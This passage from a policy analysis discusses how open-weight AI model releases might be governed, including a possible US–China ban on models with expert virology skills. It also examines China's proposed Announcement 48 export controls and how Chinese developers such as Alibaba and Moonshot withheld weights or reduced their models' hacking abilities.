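Their own criticism of other treaties applies less to a ban on release than it seems to, because a ban would require much less of governments. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI because militaries "desire precisely these hazardous capabilities" and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. Under a ban on release, a government could still build the model, use it for vaccine research and keep it secret from its rivals. It would only have to prevent terrorists from getting it, which it should want anyway, since an engineered virus could spread to its own population.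 That makes virology a better subject for agreement than hacking, where a state may see some advantage in letting friendly criminals have good tools.

Defining an expert is harder. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a model may answer exam questions as well as a virologist but give a beginner little useful help in the laboratory. If the test is too easy to pass, the ban will cover useful biology models. If it requires proof that novices can make a virus, getting that proof will take months and may come too late. Evaluators would also have to test the model after removing its safeguards and training it further on biology, because somebody will do both once the weights are public.

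A reasonable rule might use difficult, unpublished tests and forbid release when the result is uncertain. This would block some harmless models, but that seems acceptable if the ban remains narrow, because a developer could often remove the dangerous knowledge and release the model without it. The evidence that such removal works is mixed.

### Release in tiers

A single red line does not cover models that are dangerous but not catastrophic. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous assessment of its risks. For example, a developer might publish an ordinary model immediately, give a model that is strong at hacking to defenders weeks before releasing it, and offer a model with expert virology skills only as a hosted model to vetted researchers. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was a step toward tiered release.

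Rules for releasing open-weight models are still weak. The European Union has a voluntary code that encourages developers to build in safeguards before release and tell later users about the risks. Elsewhere, *Beyond the Binary* points out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

The Manhattan Institute suggests giving American laboratories protection from antitrust law, which they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the laboratories would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This should encourage careful releases by American companies and might draw some users away from Chinese models. It would give Chinese developers no reason to be careful, because they have no use for American antitrust protection.

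Tiers only hold if the least cautious capable developer accepts them, so any agreement would need both China and the United States.

### What the US–China dialogue covers

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May and agreed to it at their Washington summit in September. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November and called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

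Neither government has published anything that puts open weights on the agenda. The closest topic is the possible spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, which Bessent said future talks could address, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. It would be hard to discuss that for long without discussing open-weight models. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that the two sides also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A shared test would be useful for any ban that depended on a model's skill in virology.

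The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. The main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session that month.

A general limit on open weights would conflict with the positions of both Trump and Xi. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but he also promotes open-source AI as a way for poorer countries to catch up, and has proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging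 economies. A narrow ban on models that help make viruses might be acceptable if the two governments presented it as a measure against terrorism.

### Detecting and answering a breach

A public release is easy to detect, but by the time a government institute has tested the model, anyone could have downloaded it. An agreement would therefore need checks before release as well.

China's rules provide some basis for inspections. Regulators there can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, and some services need a security assessment before they launch. But the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the rules don't give outside evaluators continuing access to a laboratory during training. Amodei has proposed that kind of access for American companies, though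 American law doesn't require it either. Foreign inspectors would be even more controversial. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could protect commercial and military secrets by inspecting a rival's code on site and reporting only whether the project complies, though they call the idea speculative.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up could help with leaks. If a company discovered that someone had stolen the weights of a dangerous model, its government could warn the other before the weights appeared online. Both could then ask hosting sites to block the files and makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. A government might hesitate to admit such a failure to a rival, but it would be more likely to admit it if the agreement treated promptly reported leaks less severely than deliberate releases.

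After a deliberate release, the urgent work would be defensive. The main download sites could also remove the model, which would at least slow casual users. Punishment would come later and serve only to protect the agreement. The threat of it would be more believable if the members had agreed on the penalty in advance, for example denying advanced chips to any developer that published a forbidden model.

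That penalty would deter developers only if those that obeyed the rules could get the chips. The United States restricts the chips mainly to stay ahead of China, and would be reluctant to relax those restrictions in exchange for more careful releases. Unless it relaxed them, a Chinese developer would have little to lose by publishing a model's weights.

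## Why China moved to limit its own open models

Chinese developers publish nearly all of the most capable open-weight models, and their government long encouraged them to. In October 2026 it proposed requiring export licences for the strongest ones. That autumn one large developer withheld its best model's weights, and two others reduced their new models' hacking abilities. This is the best available test of what leads a state to restrict its own open models. China seems to have acted mainly for its own reasons, and there is little sign that foreign threats were decisive.

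### What China gained from openness

A company that trails the leaders has trouble persuading foreigners to trust its models. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories won trust, brand recognition and worldwide use by publishing their weights, though doing so cost them revenue. Open weights also suit a country short of advanced chips, because foreign users run the models on their own chips.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* shows how far China's open models have spread. Rakuten launched Japan's largest model in March 2026, partly with government money, and the model's configuration files revealed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen as its base. Countries without a frontier laboratory have to build on someone else's model, which gives China some influence over them.

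China also set up an institution to spread its AI. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the same day. The next day Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference, also in Shanghai, to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China (2026). He also warned in the speech of the risks of AI's advance.

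Other parts of the government were already placing conditions on open models. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the planning ministry linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that the national standards body began drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

### The ministry's meetings with developers

In July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with developers including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Its unnamed sources said the meetings covered limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

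Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, analysed the report in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* He reasoned that Beijing already had the power to stop open releases, so officials could not have been worried enough to use it. He suggested that a sign of change would be either a laboratory switching from publishing its best model to offering it only as a hosted service, or an open-weight model with limits that the government had required.

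Work on new rules had started before Washington accused Moonshot in July of distilling American models. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) summarises an account from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media outlet of China's state broadcaster. According to that account, work on the draft began in the first half of 2026, and officials consulted research institutes, industry groups and leading companies. Two lawyers quoted there said the text had changed since an earlier draft and reflected several of the companies' concerns. The rules may therefore partly show what the companies were willing to accept.

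### What Announcement 48 would control

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Companies would be barred from exporting prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones. In recent years the ministry has mostly used the catalogue for technologies such as rare-earth processing, where other countries depend on China.

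For large models, the draft would require a licence to export "core technology". This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, the design of the model, and methods for training it and running it efficiently. The requirement would apply to any model that meets one of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
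- It ranks in the global top ten on a recognised measure.

The first figure also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's SB 53, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice. The ranking test is much vaguer. Rankings can be based on overall performance, skill in a particular field, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name the organisations whose rankings matter. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the test uses a model's rank at the time of export.

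Separate entries deal with misuse. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities would need a licence, since defenders use them too. The biomedical part would prohibit exports of techniques for giving pathogens new abilities.

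It is unclear how the hacking entries would apply to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide from a Beijing law firm, suggests that this may depend partly on whether a system is specifically or mainly for a sensitive use. On that reading, the prohibition might not cover a chatbot that can write exploits, even though it would cover a less capable program sold as a hacking tool.

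### Which models meet the tests

As of 20 October, ChinaTalk counted only four Chinese models since mid-2024 with at least two trillion parameters. They were Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max have since joined them.

The largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of the computing power that the first test sets as its threshold. If they grew fivefold a year, as frontier runs do, they would reach the threshold in about a year. If they only doubled each year, they would take about 2.3 years.

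| Test | Models that meet it | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | No released Chinese model as of 20 October | Use less computing |
| Two trillion parameters | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen4-Max | Build a slightly smaller model |
| Global top ten | Depends on the ranking | Publish before anyone has ranked the model |

ChinaTalk points out that a developer chooses how many parameters its model has, so it could stop at 1.9 trillion. Alibaba would give up a lot by doing so. The company said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

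Size is also a poor guide to danger. Z.ai has never released a model above two trillion parameters, yet its GLM-5.3 matched one of Claude Mythos Preview's most dangerous skills. The ranking test could still cover GLM-5.3's successors, but leaderboards can't rank a model that nobody outside the company has used. If officials rely on public rankings, a developer might avoid the test by posting the weights on launch day, whereas offering a hosted version first would give leaderboards time to rank the model. The rule could therefore discourage developers from letting outsiders examine a model before its weights become irrevocably public.

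The draft also gives developers a reason to publish large models quickly, because it would exempt technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A developer with a large model nearly ready could release it before the final catalogue takes effect and avoid needing a licence.

### Whether posting weights counts as an export

The ministry answered questions about the draft the day it appeared. Companies that open-source AI technology would get "automatic licences" and could generally export as soon as they filed, according to the full text in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). This implies that posting a covered model's weights for the first time would be an export, but one that officials would rarely stop. The exemption would apply once the weights were public.

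Akin describes the promised automatic licences as available for restricted technologies, so they would not help a developer whose model fell under the prohibition on malicious code. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat these arrangements as already in force. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

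A temporary duty to register exports took effect at once, but it is also unclear whether this covers open-weight releases. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. These cases don't explicitly include uploading weights for anyone to download, though an open licence does permit use abroad. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they need to register.

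At least two developers seem to have registered. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the procedure and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. If that is accurate, registration delayed them by less than a week. But the only account comes from state media, which had reason to reassure foreign customers.

The rules would be least strict for hosted models. Foreigners could use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without an export licence. If the developer delivered the weights to a foreign customer, it would need a licence even if it kept the intellectual property. Running the model on its own servers abroad would also count as an export, but the developer could get an automatic licence.

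The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of both the controlled technologies and the registration duty remained unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still treats the additions as a proposal. Registration was therefore the only part in force, and there is no public report that the ministry has used it to block an open-weight release.

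### What the companies did

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after the consultation closed, and did not publish its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. The model would probably meet two of the draft's three tests, because it has 2.4 trillion parameters and, according to Alibaba, ranks sixth on Code Arena, a public programming leaderboard. Alibaba promised smaller open-weight models in the same series "soon", but *Qwen4-Max Released* (TecAdmin, 2026) notes that the company gave no sizes, licence or date.

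Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October. It promised to publish the weights by 4 November, but first tried to make the model worse at hacking. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent. K3.1 Pro therefore failed twice as often, but it was still better at hacking than K3. Nobody outside the company had verified the results.

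The effect may have been modest because of how Moonshot built the new model. Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company reused K3's base and changed mainly the later training. If so, Moonshot could filter what it added, but the model would keep whatever the base had already learned about hacking.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak limit if the frontier includes closed models. K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking, so Moonshot could publish a much more dangerous model and still stay within the limit.

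Ding and Anderson report that Tencent also reduced the hacking functions of Hy4 before releasing it in early November. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event that month that models' hacking skills, and soon their biological ones, would become capable of real harm. Z.ai conducted security reviews in August, before it published GLM-5.3. This was two months before the draft appeared, but after the ministry's reported meetings, which Z.ai had attended.

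### Protecting Chinese technology

One explanation is that Beijing wants to stop foreigners from acquiring valuable technology. The registration rule for changes of ownership fits this well. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and Chinese regulators later had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk says that under the new rules a similar deal would need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad first.

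Chinese commentary presents the draft in much the same way. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that American investment rules have led some US funds to demand that Chinese companies leave China. Its example is an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. The announcement's 12 solar entries also suggest an interest in industrial advantage, although the ministry justifies them partly by solar technology's growing use in defence and space.

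But this explanation doesn't account for limits on open weights. A government that mainly wanted to keep its companies' models from foreigners would not promise near-automatic approval for publishing the weights. The draft makes more sense as a way to stop sales of companies and of what developers don't publish, such as training code.

### Fear of attacks on China

The ministry gives security as its first reason. It says AI-driven malicious code could be used against China's infrastructure, defence industry and government, and that the danger would extend to other countries if non-state actors obtained the code. Chinese hospitals and power companies run vulnerable software, and a foreign criminal can use a Chinese model against them as easily as against anyone else.

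This explanation fits the reductions in hacking ability better than protection of intellectual property does. Moonshot says it kept K3.1 Pro's general programming skills, which are worth far more to a competitor than hacking ability. The companies had also seen a year of evidence that hacking was becoming a serious problem. But CrowdStrike's October report on Chinese-linked hackers can't have prompted the draft, because the campaign it described began the day after the draft appeared.

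The security explanation also has gaps. The draft would not restrict foreign access to hosted models, though hackers use those too. That is defensible, since providers can at least monitor how hosted models are used. It is harder to explain why a government worried about misuse would approve open releases almost automatically. The government may expect the prohibition on malicious code to catch the dangerous releases, or it may not be very worried yet.

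Officials may also plan to deal with misuse through other rules. In early November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the agency was speeding up safety standards for AI developers and wanted security measures built in during development. Unlike an export catalogue, such standards would apply to models that never leave China.

### Commercial strategy

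A simpler explanation for Alibaba's decision is that a hosted model brings in money, and few users could afford the hardware to run a 2.4-trillion-parameter model anyway. Smaller open models would still attract developers to the Qwen family. Webster reports that Alibaba had already kept its best model private by April 2026. He attributed this to company strategy because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish theirs.

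If the ministry's promise of quick approval was reliable, Alibaba could have published Qwen4-Max's weights with little delay. The company may have doubted the promise, or wanted to avoid annoying officials who were still writing the rules. But it had enough commercial reason to withhold the weights even without a rule.

Commercial interests could also explain part of the caution about hacking. Z.ai sells access to its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, and a developer whose model became notorious for cyberattacks could lose such partners. A developer can easily say that a model is safer, and nobody has shown that the changes would survive further training by a determined user.

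### Pressure from Washington

American pressure may have made Chinese developers more careful, but it is a poor explanation for the announcement. Officials began the draft before the July accusations and published it a few weeks after Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue. The American measures mostly restricted chips or federal use, so China would not have eased them by publishing fewer weights.

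Beijing has used the catalogue in a dispute with Washington before. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business, China added algorithms to the list, which gave it a say over any sale. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary from Hong Kong, reads the 2026 draft similarly, arguing that the United States controls chips and design software and that China now has technologies of its own to bargain with. If that is right, American pressure led China to seek more leverage rather than give in to a threat.

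The ministry says the rules target no particular country. It also promises easier exports for capacity-building among members of the new Shanghai organisation, so China could use licences to reward friendly governments.

Fear of misuse probably best explains the weaker hacking skills, while commercial strategy probably best explains why Alibaba kept its flagship closed. The announcement seems to reflect both a desire to protect Chinese technology and a real but limited concern about security.

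### What would separate deterrence from self-interest

Both signs that Webster suggested have partly appeared. Alibaba has withheld a flagship model, and open models have come with reduced hacking skills. But he was looking for limits required by the government, and there is no public evidence that it required these. The companies' actions so far fit several explanations.

The ministry's licensing decisions would reveal more about its motives. If it approved a huge model with ordinary skills but refused a smaller one that was good at hacking, that would point to fear of misuse. If it approved every open release and blocked only takeovers and private sales, the rules would be about protecting assets. Approving exports to members of the Shanghai organisation while refusing similar ones to American companies would suggest it wanted influence.

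| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property | Refusals concentrated on takeovers, private sales and training methods |
| Fear of attacks on China | Limits on dangerous skills at any model size, inside China as well as abroad |
| Commercial strategy | Alibaba sells full copies of Qwen4-Max privately, or publishes them once a better model replaces it |
| American pressure | Restraint that starts after a specific threat and ends when Washington withdraws it |

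Evidence of deterrence would have to show that the restraint followed a threat. The evidence would be strong if, for example, Washington threatened to cut off a developer's overseas computing unless it withheld a particular model, and the developer then cancelled the release while its competitors went ahead with theirs. It would be stronger still if internal records showed that the developer had intended to publish. No such case has come to light.

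Independent tests would also help show the companies' motives. If the smaller Qwen4 models are also weak at hacking for their size, Alibaba is probably concerned about more than revenue. Testers could retrain K3.1 Pro on hacking material and measure how much of the lost ability returns. A company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to make the reduction hard to reverse.

Other governments can't use threats to produce restraint that comes from China's own fear of misuse. They could strengthen that fear by sharing evidence of attacks and of what open models can do, which would be cheaper and safer than sanctions.

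### Who could fill the gap

Other Chinese developers could fill some of the gap first. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models have stayed below two trillion parameters, and if the ministry keeps its promise, even models above that size could come out with little delay.

If China really did withdraw its open models, they would be harder to replace. Webster wrote in July that Chinese laboratories supplied nearly all the world's up-to-date open language models. Meta has said it plans to publish Muse Spark 1.2, and in March Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which companies including France's Mistral and India's Sarvam pool data, research and computing to build open frontier models. American companies have enough chips to build open models stronger than anything China has published, but most of the leading companies make their money from hosted access. Nvidia has the clearest reason to pay for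 open alternatives because it sells chips.
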